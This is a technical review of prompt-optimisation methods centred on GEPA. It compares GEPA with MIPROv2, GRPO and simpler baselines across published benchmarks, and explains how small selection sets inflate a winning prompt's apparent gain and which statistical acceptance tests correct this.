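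GEPA's front leaves out some prompts that the usual Pareto front would include. If D had scored 0.5 on the email with two questions, no prompt would dominate it, because it would still beat A on the Spanish email and B on the other three. But it would not be the best on any email, so GEPA would never choose it as a parent. All-rounders like this stay in the pool, and GEPA can still return one at the end if it has the highest average.

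The counts also differ less between prompts when the metric only marks answers right or wrong. Every prompt that gets an example right ties for best on it, and if none gets it right, they all tie at zero. Suppose two prompts on the front answer 180 and 150 of 300 examples correctly, and every prompt in the pool fails on 60 of the 300. Those 60 add to both counts, making them 240 and 210, so GEPA picks the better prompt only slightly more often.

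### Merging two lineages

GEPA's version of crossover exchanges whole prompts between candidates. Suppose one line of rewrites has improved the shop's search prompt and left the reply prompt alone, while another has done the opposite. A merge takes the new search prompt from the first and the new reply prompt from the second, without using a language model.

GEPA merges two candidates only if they have a common ancestor, neither descends from the other, and both score at least as well as that ancestor. One candidate must also have changed a component that the other left unchanged. If both changed the same component, GEPA takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Few pairs meet these conditions, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run. Merging is optional, and is on by default in DSPy but off by default in the GEPA library.

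### MIPROv2 and GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with another prompt optimiser and with a method that trains the model's weights.

The prompt optimiser MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. In one set-up, it first prepared 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each component, taking the examples from the system's successful runs. This gives 324 possible pairings for one component and more than 100,000 combinations for a system with two. MIPROv2 cannot test them all, so it uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model estimates from the combinations tested so far which choices tend to score well, and MIPROv2 uses these estimates to pick what to test next. The instructions are fixed before the search starts, so a failure during the search can count against an instruction but does not lead to a better one.

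Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, 12 in these experiments. If answer $i$ scores $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. If three of the 12 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. If all 12 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

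GRPO needs many rollouts because it uses only a numerical reward from each one. Agrawal and colleagues ran it for 500 training steps, with 12 answers to each of four questions per step, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

### The original results

The main comparison covers four tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In HoVer, the system must find all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether answers follow constraints such as mentioning a word at least three times, and its held-out examples use constraints absent from the training data. In PUPA, a trusted model gets help from an outside model while revealing as little private information as possible, and the metric combines the quality of the answer with the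 amount of information leaked.

Each task had between 111 and 150 training examples, 111 to 300 selection examples and 221 to 300 held-out examples. MIPROv2 used from 2,270 rollouts on PUPA to 6,926 on HoVer, and GEPA's budget matched MIPROv2's to within about 10 per cent. The task models were Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. GRPO appears only with Qwen3 8B, whose weights are public. The table gives scores on held-out examples.

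| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 8B* | | | | | |
| Starting prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| GEPA, always rewriting the best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| GEPA with merging | 64.3 | 28.2 | 51.7 | 86.3 | 57.6 |
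| *GPT-4.1 mini* | | | | | |
| Starting prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 52.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 67.0 |
| GEPA with merging | 65.7 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 96.5 | 68.7 |

GEPA without merging beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models, by an average of 6.2 points with Qwen3 8B and 7.3 with GPT-4.1 mini. The abstract of the conference version, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gives the lead as more than 10 percentage points. In these results, the lead is that large only on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini and on PUPA with both models.

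GEPA's published lead over GRPO also varies. On these four tasks, it averages 10.1 points and is largest on HotpotQA, at 19.0, although the preprint's abstract gives the maximum as 20 per cent. The conference abstract reports an average of 6 points over six tasks, with a maximum of 19. The two additional tasks are problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and the mathematics questions in LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark. If the first four results stand, GRPO must have done better than GEPA on the two mathematics tasks combined for the average to fall from 10 to 6. The six-task average is the fairer summary, and its difference from the four-task average shows how much the lead depends on which tasks are included.

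The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt for Qwen3 8B after 678 rollouts, compared with GRPO's 24,000. But on this task GEPA improved on the starting prompts by only 1.7 points, equivalent to five of the 294 held-out examples, and GRPO made the model slightly worse. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had its 19-point lead, it took 6,438 rollouts to find its best prompt, so GRPO used less than four times as many. The largest saving and the largest gain therefore come from different tasks. The comparison also favours GEPA because it counts all the rollouts in a GRPO run but only those GEPA used before finding its best prompt.

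GRPO may have been a weak baseline here. It raised Qwen3 8B's average by just 2.3 points, and Agrawal and colleagues tried only a few training settings by hand. They cite earlier studies that trained all the weights with GRPO and used between 100,000 and 512,000 rollouts. When they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, they found a similar gap between GEPA and GRPO, which suggests that using LoRA in the main experiments was not the main problem. They expect weight training to work better than GEPA when data and rollouts are plentiful, so the results support GEPA mainly for cases where rollouts are limited.

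The row for GEPA "always rewriting the best average" shows the effect of removing Pareto selection. With that rule, Qwen3 8B averaged 54.9, 6.4 points lower than with Pareto selection. That is about level with MIPROv2, so written feedback alone would not have put GEPA ahead. The starting prompts averaged 48.9, so roughly half of GEPA's improvement on this model depended on how it chose parents. However, the experiment covers only one model, and the table gives no range over repeated runs.

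Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 1.7 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 3.7, and it left Qwen3 8B well below its starting score on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came too early for Qwen3 8B, before its lines of descent differed enough to be worth combining. They used the same merge settings for both models and did not test this explanation.

GEPA's prompts are also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because MIPROv2 adds up to four worked examples to each prompt. The average saving is unclear, because Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA's prompts as around 33 per cent shorter in one place and as less than 33 per cent of the length in another. The saving recurs each time the system runs. The searches cost about the same in the GPT-4.1 mini experiments, at $86 for GEPA and $76 for MIPROv2. All of these figures come from GEPA's developers, so independent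 comparisons are needed to show whether its lead holds elsewhere.

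## Does evolutionary search beat simpler ways of improving a prompt?

Writing many prompts, scoring them and keeping the best will tend to improve on a poor starting prompt, even without evolution. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other elaborate optimisers and with weight training, so it is unclear how much of its gain a simpler method would have achieved. Several studies from 2026 tested simpler alternatives: sampling prompts without feedback, revising one prompt repeatedly, writing one by hand, or giving the task model more attempts at each problem.

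### What a fair comparison holds equal

Methods being compared should have the same budget, as GEPA and MIPROv2 roughly did. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), which compares GEPA with an agent that plans its own search, gave both the same number of task-model calls and the same optimiser model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A comparison should also report tokens or money, because methods with equal rollouts can still differ in cost. A long prompt makes every rollout more expensive, and an agent may use many tokens thinking between rollouts.

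The choice of optimiser model can also make a large difference. *RLPE* (2026), which trains a small Qwen model to write prompts, gave several models the same starting prompts to revise. On the Enigmata benchmark, the trained model's revisions raised scores by 9.6 points, more than three times the gain from any other model's.

A comparison also needs to start from a competent prompt or include a hand-written one as a baseline. Otherwise the search gets credit for adding instructions that any developer would have included.

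Searches need repeating too, because chance affects both the rewrites and the scores. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* ran its whole experiment twice on one Qwen model. GEPA raised accuracy on competition maths by 4.8 points in the first run and 7.6 in the second. Three of the four optimised texts differed between the runs, and the first run had many more server failures, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in gains.

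The scores have to come from held-out examples, ideally with a control for prompt length. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt of a component that asks questions. The winning prompt seemed to gain 87 per cent on the tasks used to select it, but on 24 fresh tasks the gain was 0.027 and not statistically significant. The original prompt did just as well when padded to the same length with meaningless text.

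### Sampling prompts and keeping the best

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) introduces a deliberately simple search called DCPS. A model writes a prompt from a few random training examples, and DCPS scores that prompt on 15 to 50 selection examples and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The model writes each new prompt from another random draw of examples, without parent prompts, crossover or written feedback. The table compares DCPS with GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini.

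| Task | DCPS score | GEPA score | DCPS rollouts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench maths | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 | 1,839 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

The starting prompts averaged 50.2, so random sampling improved on them as much as GEPA did, at an average cost of $7.70 compared with $11.34 for GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, DCPS averaged 62.1 and GEPA averaged 62.5. The sampled prompts were also between a sixth and a third as long as GEPA's.

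DCPS tied with GEPA partly because Chen raised its HoVer budget to GEPA's level after it scored only 45.7 with 620 rollouts. With the original HoVer score, DCPS would have averaged 59.6, which is 1.5 points below GEPA. Most of these figures come from single runs, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that either method is better.

GEPA's lead on HotpotQA is harder to dismiss. Giving DCPS 6,120 rollouts narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 1.3 with GPT-4.1 mini, but DCPS got slightly worse with Qwen3 8B. Chen suggests that reading traces may help GEPA find which step failed on multi-step questions. The experiment cannot confirm this because DCPS drops the Pareto front and merging as well as the traces.

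Chen applied the same control to StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the optimiser model during the search. Without the training, results were about the same on classification, but 1.8 points lower on a large multiple-choice test and 4.4 points lower on inferring instructions from examples. Running the untrained version for about three times as long closed the 4.4-point gap.

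### Revising a single prompt

In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026; a different Chen) kept the written feedback but dropped the population. In their method, NPO, an optimiser model they call the "teacher" reads feedback from rollouts and repeatedly revises a single prompt. NPO matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games it was roughly level with GEPA, while GRPO beat both on some tasks less suited to prompt optimisation. Chang and Chen describe the results as preliminary.

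This seems to conflict with Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, in which making GEPA always rewrite its best prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 6.4 points. Chang and Chen suggest that a teacher's reasoning can partly replace a complex search, which would explain the difference. A weak optimiser model often writes revisions that don't improve the prompt, so it helps to keep other prompts to work from. A stronger model should need these alternatives less, so the Pareto front should matter less as models improve.

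A more sophisticated search does not reliably do better. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared a random search informed by errors, a genetic algorithm and a team of agents that runs code to diagnose failures. None was best on all three benchmarks.

### One-line and hand-written prompts

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compared two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, with a one-line prompt and a carefully hand-written one. SkillOpt makes small edits to a file of advice that accompanies the prompt and keeps an edit only if the selection score rises. The task models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, ran on local computers, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the optimiser model throughout. The table gives scores on 500 held-out HotpotQA questions, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, and on 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500, measured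 by exact match.

| | One-line | Hand-written | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

Nothing beat the one-line prompt on HotpotQA. GEPA's search with Qwen returned it unchanged, and the hand-written prompt made both models perform worse. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, GEPA ran for almost ten hours and made 1,290 metric calls before returning that prompt unchanged too. SkillOpt's edit for Qwen raised the selection score by 15.6 points but lowered the held-out score by 3.2.

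Agrawal and colleagues reported gains of 20 points or more on HotpotQA. Their system had to search Wikipedia using several prompts, whereas the model here received the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones. The models here were also newer. Both differences leave less room for better instructions to improve the results.

On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt scored 3.6 points higher than the hand-written prompt with each model. With DeepSeek, 18 problems went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its output limit under the hand-written prompt without giving a final answer. In the other six, it had given the right answer in a form the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The audit found no case in which GEPA had corrected faulty mathematics.

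A person could have written the rules that fixed these problems in a few lines, but only after noticing the problems. GEPA found them by reading traces, so here the search replaced some debugging. However, its prompt was so much longer that the average number of tokens per successful response with Qwen rose by 63 per cent.

### Spending the budget on more attempts

Some searches optimise an agent's whole harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The obvious alternative is test-time scaling, which leaves the harness unchanged and gives the model more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method was limited to five attempts per task, and the scores below are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4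 mini.

| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolved over five rounds | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Without unit tests, the model itself chose among its five separate attempts, while the other two methods returned their last attempt. With unit tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The evolved harness scored lower than repeated attempts in both settings. When Wang and colleagues counted the share of all the evolved harness's attempts that passed the tests, it scored 69.7, barely above the original harness, so most of its apparent gain came from having five tries.

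The table does not show one possible advantage of evolution. Making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every future task, while a better harness takes no extra compute once found. Wang and colleagues therefore evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The evolved harness averaged 63.2 on those 34 tasks, the same as the original.

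Five rounds is a short search, and longer ones may do better. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), harnesses evolved by Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept improving as the budget rose from 24 to 48 hours and from 10 to 20 rounds. That experiment compares longer searches with shorter ones, so it doesn't show whether spending the extra day on repeated attempts would have worked better.

Wang and colleagues did find a large advantage on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Using Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for one with a fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Each agent had 2,000 actions. The games left more room for improvement than the command-line tasks and gave detailed feedback throughout. But each game got its own harness, so this is closer to an agent taking notes while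 it learns a game than to a search for instructions that work elsewhere.

### How a small budget can disappear

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, asked which part of a harness is worth optimising. They divided the harness text into four slots: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and control rules such as when to stop. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both the task model and the optimiser. It attempted 134 held-out tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

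| What GEPA optimised | Rollouts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 64.2% |
| The whole text at once | 64 | 64.2% |
| All four slots in turn | 16 each | 65.7% |
| Control rules only | 32 | 76.1% |
| Control rules only | 64 | 72.4% |

Splitting the budget failed because GEPA must score a rewrite on the whole selection set before keeping it. Sixteen rollouts were too few to do this even once, so all four slots stayed empty. The 1.5-point difference from the original harness is therefore noise.

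The control rules were instructions to the agent not to repeat an action that had done nothing, to open closed containers before taking things from them, to check that it was holding an object before trying to place it, and to stop when finished. Evolving the role, strategy or format alone gave no significant gain.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend concentrating a small budget on the most valuable slot, but they identified that slot from the same 134 tasks on which they report its gain. The 32-rollout result would remain significant after correcting for having tried four slots. The 64-rollout result is not significant even without that correction, and in further runs with a larger total budget, control rules gained only 5.2 points, also not significant. A developer would also need to know which slot matters before starting, and finding out uses rollouts. The study is better evidence that a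 budget can be too small to split than that control rules are the right place to use it.

### When a search is worth running

Prompt optimisation can help a great deal in applied work. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used GEPA to optimise prompts for deciding whether a clinical note contains an error. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9 to 78.5 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 57.8 to 69.0. Two doctors who had done the same task scored 79.6 and 71.6.

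The conditions were good for a search, with 2,189 training notes, 574 selection notes, and feedback that gave the optimiser model the faulty sentence and its correction. The training notes came from exam-style cases, but GPT-5 also improved on real hospital notes, from 57.6 to 72.9 per cent. The two smallest models, with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, did not benefit. Myles and colleagues compared GEPA only with the benchmark's own prompt, so a simpler search might have done as well.

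A weak starting prompt usually leaves more room for improvement. When *RLPE* had models revise prompts they had written themselves, scores rose by at most three points on any benchmark, except that the untrained Qwen model gained nine points on PlanBench, where its first prompts had been poor. But a bad enough starting prompt can also trap a search. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for grade-school maths and lowered accuracy from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent. The paper's own method, which can restart at random, reached 87.6 per cent from the same prompt.

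The fault also has to be one that a written rule can fix. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and found no useful control rules even when they used the whole budget to search for them. They attributed this to a lack of recurring mistakes that a general rule could prevent. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the agent kept trying to take things out of closed containers, which a one-sentence rule could prevent.

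Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer a way to express such differences between tasks. They split the variation in scores into differences between prompts and random variation between answers to the same prompt. If $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance in true accuracy between prompts and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance of a single answer's score, then the average over $n$ independent answers varies between prompts by

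$$\sigma_P^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}.$$

Suppose the prompts a model writes for a task have true accuracies of around 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of two points, and each prompt is scored on 100 answers marked right or wrong. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so real differences between prompts account for only about 16 per cent of the variance in scores. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points, the share would be about 83 per cent. A developer can estimate both standard deviations, the one from chance and the one from real differences, by running a handful of varied prompts several times each, which takes far fewer model calls than a full search.

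## Why does the winning prompt look better than it is, and what corrects this?

Even with a sound metric, part of the winning prompt's lead is usually due to luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. How much of the lead is luck depends on both the real differences between prompts and the chance differences in their scores, two kinds of variation that Gao and colleagues separated.

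### How much of the lead is luck

Hu and Tang model a single round of search. The optimiser model writes $K$ rewrites of the current prompt, and the search scores them all on the same selection set. The rewrites' true effects on accuracy have a standard deviation of $s$, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of $e$ to each measured effect. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and real differences account for a share $h^2$ of their variance:

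$$\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Animal breeders use the same ratio, heritability, to predict how much of a prize cow's advantage her calves will inherit.

If effects and errors follow normal distributions, the best of the $K$ measured effects exceeds their average by $\sigma \kappa_K$. Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a share $h^2$ of this lead is real. The rest is the expected overstatement:

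$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Suppose the true effects of four rewrites have a standard deviation of 3 points, and measuring each effect on 16 selection examples gives an error of 6 points. With 256 examples, the error falls to 1.5 points.

| Selection examples | $e$ | $\sigma$ | $h^2$ | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
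| 256 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Scoring on 16 examples instead of 256 doubles the winner's apparent lead but halves its real lead. Writing more candidates increases both the real lead and the part that comes from luck. With 16 rewrites scored on 16 examples, the winner would have a real lead of 2.4 points and another 9.5 points from luck.

These leads are measured against the average rewrite, which may be worse than the current prompt. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, the rewrite that scores best on 16 examples will typically appear to raise accuracy by 1.9 points when it actually lowers it by 3.6.

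The example treats the four errors as independent, but the rewrites share part of their error because the search compares each one with the same current prompt. If that prompt scored too low by chance on the selection set, every rewrite looks better than it is. The shared part does not affect which rewrite wins, and it averages zero on a fresh selection set, so $e$ in the formula should include only the error specific to each rewrite. In Hu and Tang's experiments, this specific error made up 44 to 60 per cent of the error variance.

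To test the model, Hu and Tang picked the best rewrite in each round using a small sample of examples, then measured its lead again on other examples. With samples of 16, between 1 and 51 per cent of the lead survived, depending on the model and task. Across sample sizes from 8 to 256, the formula's estimate of this share was off by an average of 6 percentage points. It tended to be too high when a few very bad rewrites widened the spread of true effects. They took $s$ and $e$ from the same data, so the test supports the form of the equation but doesn't show that it can predict the result of a new search.

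A later check was closer to a true prediction because it used estimates of $s$ from separate pilot runs. When a search with 16 selection examples accepted a rewrite in its first round, the measured gain overstated the real gain by 9.1 points on average, and the model estimated 9.0. The model was much less accurate for individual settings. It estimated an overstatement of 5.9 points in one setting where the actual value was 1.9, and 7.0 in another where it was 12.9.

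### Most later rewrites do harm

Hu and Tang measured how often rewriting helps by taking every rewrite from a set of runs and scoring it on 600 held-out examples. In each round, the model saw the current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, then wrote four rewrites. The tasks were GSM8K, the 50-category version of TREC, and Banking77, in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types. Every run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

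| Model | Task | First-round rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
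| Qwen3.5-4B | Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

Each row comes from only one or two runs, but the pattern on TREC is clear. Almost any elaboration of "Classify the question" improves it, while most changes to an instruction that already works make it worse. A stronger optimiser model made little difference. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, 9 to 20 per cent of later rewrites helped.

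Harmful rewrites make the winner's curse worse, because a bad rewrite has to be lucky to be accepted. If a rewrite is 6 points worse than the current prompt and is measured with an error of 6 points, it will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. When it does, its score will overstate its effect by an average of 9.2 points.

If the rewrites are all about equally harmful, accuracy can fall steadily. Suppose all four are 2 points worse than the current prompt, their errors are independent, and the search draws a new selection set every round. With 16 examples and an error of 6 points, at least one rewrite will appear better in 84 per cent of rounds, so the search will lose an average of 1.7 points per round while logging each accepted rewrite as an improvement. With 256 examples, it will accept a rewrite in 32 per cent of rounds and lose an average of 0.6 points per round.

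Most searches reuse one selection set, which may slow this drift. The current prompt won on those same examples, so its score includes some luck. If that score is 8 points too high and a new rewrite does not share that luck, the rewrite must be more than 8 points better to be likely to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would block many harmful rewrites, but also useful ones with smaller gains.

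One small experiment is consistent with lock-in. Over three runs on TREC with 64 selection examples, a search that drew new examples every round accepted 33 rewrites, of which 39 per cent were harmful. A search that reused its examples accepted 16, of which 25 per cent were harmful, and had a larger final held-out gain (21.3 points compared with 14.4). The difference in harmful shares was not statistically significant, and reuse may have helped in other ways, because the reused examples also supplied the failures that the optimiser model read.

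The sizes of the errors are another sign. When a search with 16 reused examples replaced a prompt it had itself selected, it overstated the new prompt's gain by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh examples implied 9.7. The overstatement would be smaller if luck had also inflated the old prompt's score, cancelling part of the new prompt's inflation. But the experiment does not isolate this cause, and it is unclear how many real improvements lock-in prevents.

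### Whole searches on a small selection set

Hu and Tang then ran their pre-registered study, for which they had fixed the hypotheses before the first run. The failures shown to the optimiser model came from a separate pool of 256 examples, so a larger selection set improved only the measurement. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, which keeps the best rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current prompt. Each figure is an average over eight runs of 20 rounds.

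| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Inflation, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples | Inflation, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell in every setting, although the drop on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. On that task, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the search with 16 examples, while held-out accuracy barely changed.

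More accurate measurement only helps if there are good rewrites to find. On TREC, the larger set raised the held-out gain by 6 to 10 points. On Banking77 and GSM8K, it made little or no difference, because the 1.5B model wrote few instructions better than the starting sentence. The larger set also required sixteen times as many evaluations.

The TREC gains look less impressive because a simple instruction helped the 7B model nearly as much as the search with 256 examples did. Hu and Tang's 141-word instruction defined all 50 categories and raised the model's accuracy from 37.2 to 54.5 per cent. The same instruction barely helped the 1.5B model, which gained far more from instructions that included worked examples and constrained the form of the answer.

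A developer who already has a good prompt is more likely to mistake luck for progress, because there is less real improvement to find. Hu and Tang gave the newer Qwen3.5-4B an instruction from one of its own earlier searches and ran the search again. With 16 selection examples, the selection score on TREC rose by 14.8 points while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 11.7 points and held-out accuracy by 0.2. With 256 examples, the selection score rose by 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang increased the number of runs from four to eight after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

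### Overstatement in GEPA and MIPROv2

The same problem affects the scores that established optimisers use to choose prompts. Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 five times in each condition, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the optimiser model. They compared each returned prompt's gain on the selection set with its gain on 600 held-out examples.

| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | Gain on 16 selection examples | Held-out gain | Gain on 256 selection examples | Held-out gain |
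|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimised | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimised | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 selection examples, GEPA overstated its gain by 19 to 27 points. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, where the task model already scored 95 per cent, GEPA's selection score rose by 6.2 points, but the prompt was actually 0.9 points worse. A developer who runs GEPA on a small selection set therefore can't rely on the winning prompt's selection score. These results don't undermine the scores that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which came from separate held-out examples.

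However, a small selection set did not make GEPA's prompts detectably worse. In the runs that started from a one-sentence prompt, both arms had a budget of 2,250 metric calls. GEPA added an average of 91 prompts to its pool when each full test used 16 selection examples, compared with nine when each used 256. The wider search made up for the poorer measurement. Agrawal and colleagues' suggestion to use fewer selection examples is therefore reasonable, provided that the final score comes from other examples.

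MIPROv2 avoids this trade-off because it writes its instructions in advance. It chose from essentially the same 16 instructions in both arms, so extra examples could only improve the choice. On TREC, the extra examples nearly doubled the held-out gain, and the larger set did better in all five runs. With 16 examples, six to nine instructions sometimes tied for the highest score, and MIPROv2 kept whichever came first. In three of its ten runs with the small set, that was the starting prompt.

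The overstatement formula predicted the direction of these differences but not their size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was between 1.1 and 1.9 times the predicted value. One reason is that the formula describes a single choice from a pool, while GEPA also uses selection scores to decide which prompts to rewrite, so luck has already influenced which prompts are in the pool.

### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

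If greedy acceptance lets in too many lucky rewrites, a stricter test such as McNemar's could help. It compares two prompts on the same examples and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the rewrite is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining example. At even odds, it would win five out of five about 3 per cent of the time and four out of four about 6 per cent of the time, so a test at the 5 per cent level accepts the rewrite in the first case but not the second. On 16 examples, a rewrite must therefore gain at least 31 percentage points to pass.

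McNemar's test fixes the number of examples in advance. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of what it has on the rewrite at each example where the two prompts differ. If $w$ is 1 when the rewrite is right and 0 when the current prompt is right, the stake $E$ becomes

$$E \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w - 1)\right).$$

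A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the rewrite if the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value. If the rewrite is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever growing that much is at most one in 20. This limit holds however often the program checks the stake, so statisticians call such tests "anytime-valid".

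This protection makes the test hard to pass. Eight straight wins bring the stake to 25.6, but a rewrite with one loss needs ten wins. On a 16-example set, PACE can't accept a gain of less than 50 percentage points.

The guarantee also covers only one rewrite, chosen in advance and tested on fresh examples. A search that tests a hundred useless rewrites this way will accept up to five on average. As Hu and Tang point out, picking the best of four rewrites before testing it, or reusing the examples from round to round, invalidates the guarantee even for a single rewrite. The same applies to McNemar's test.

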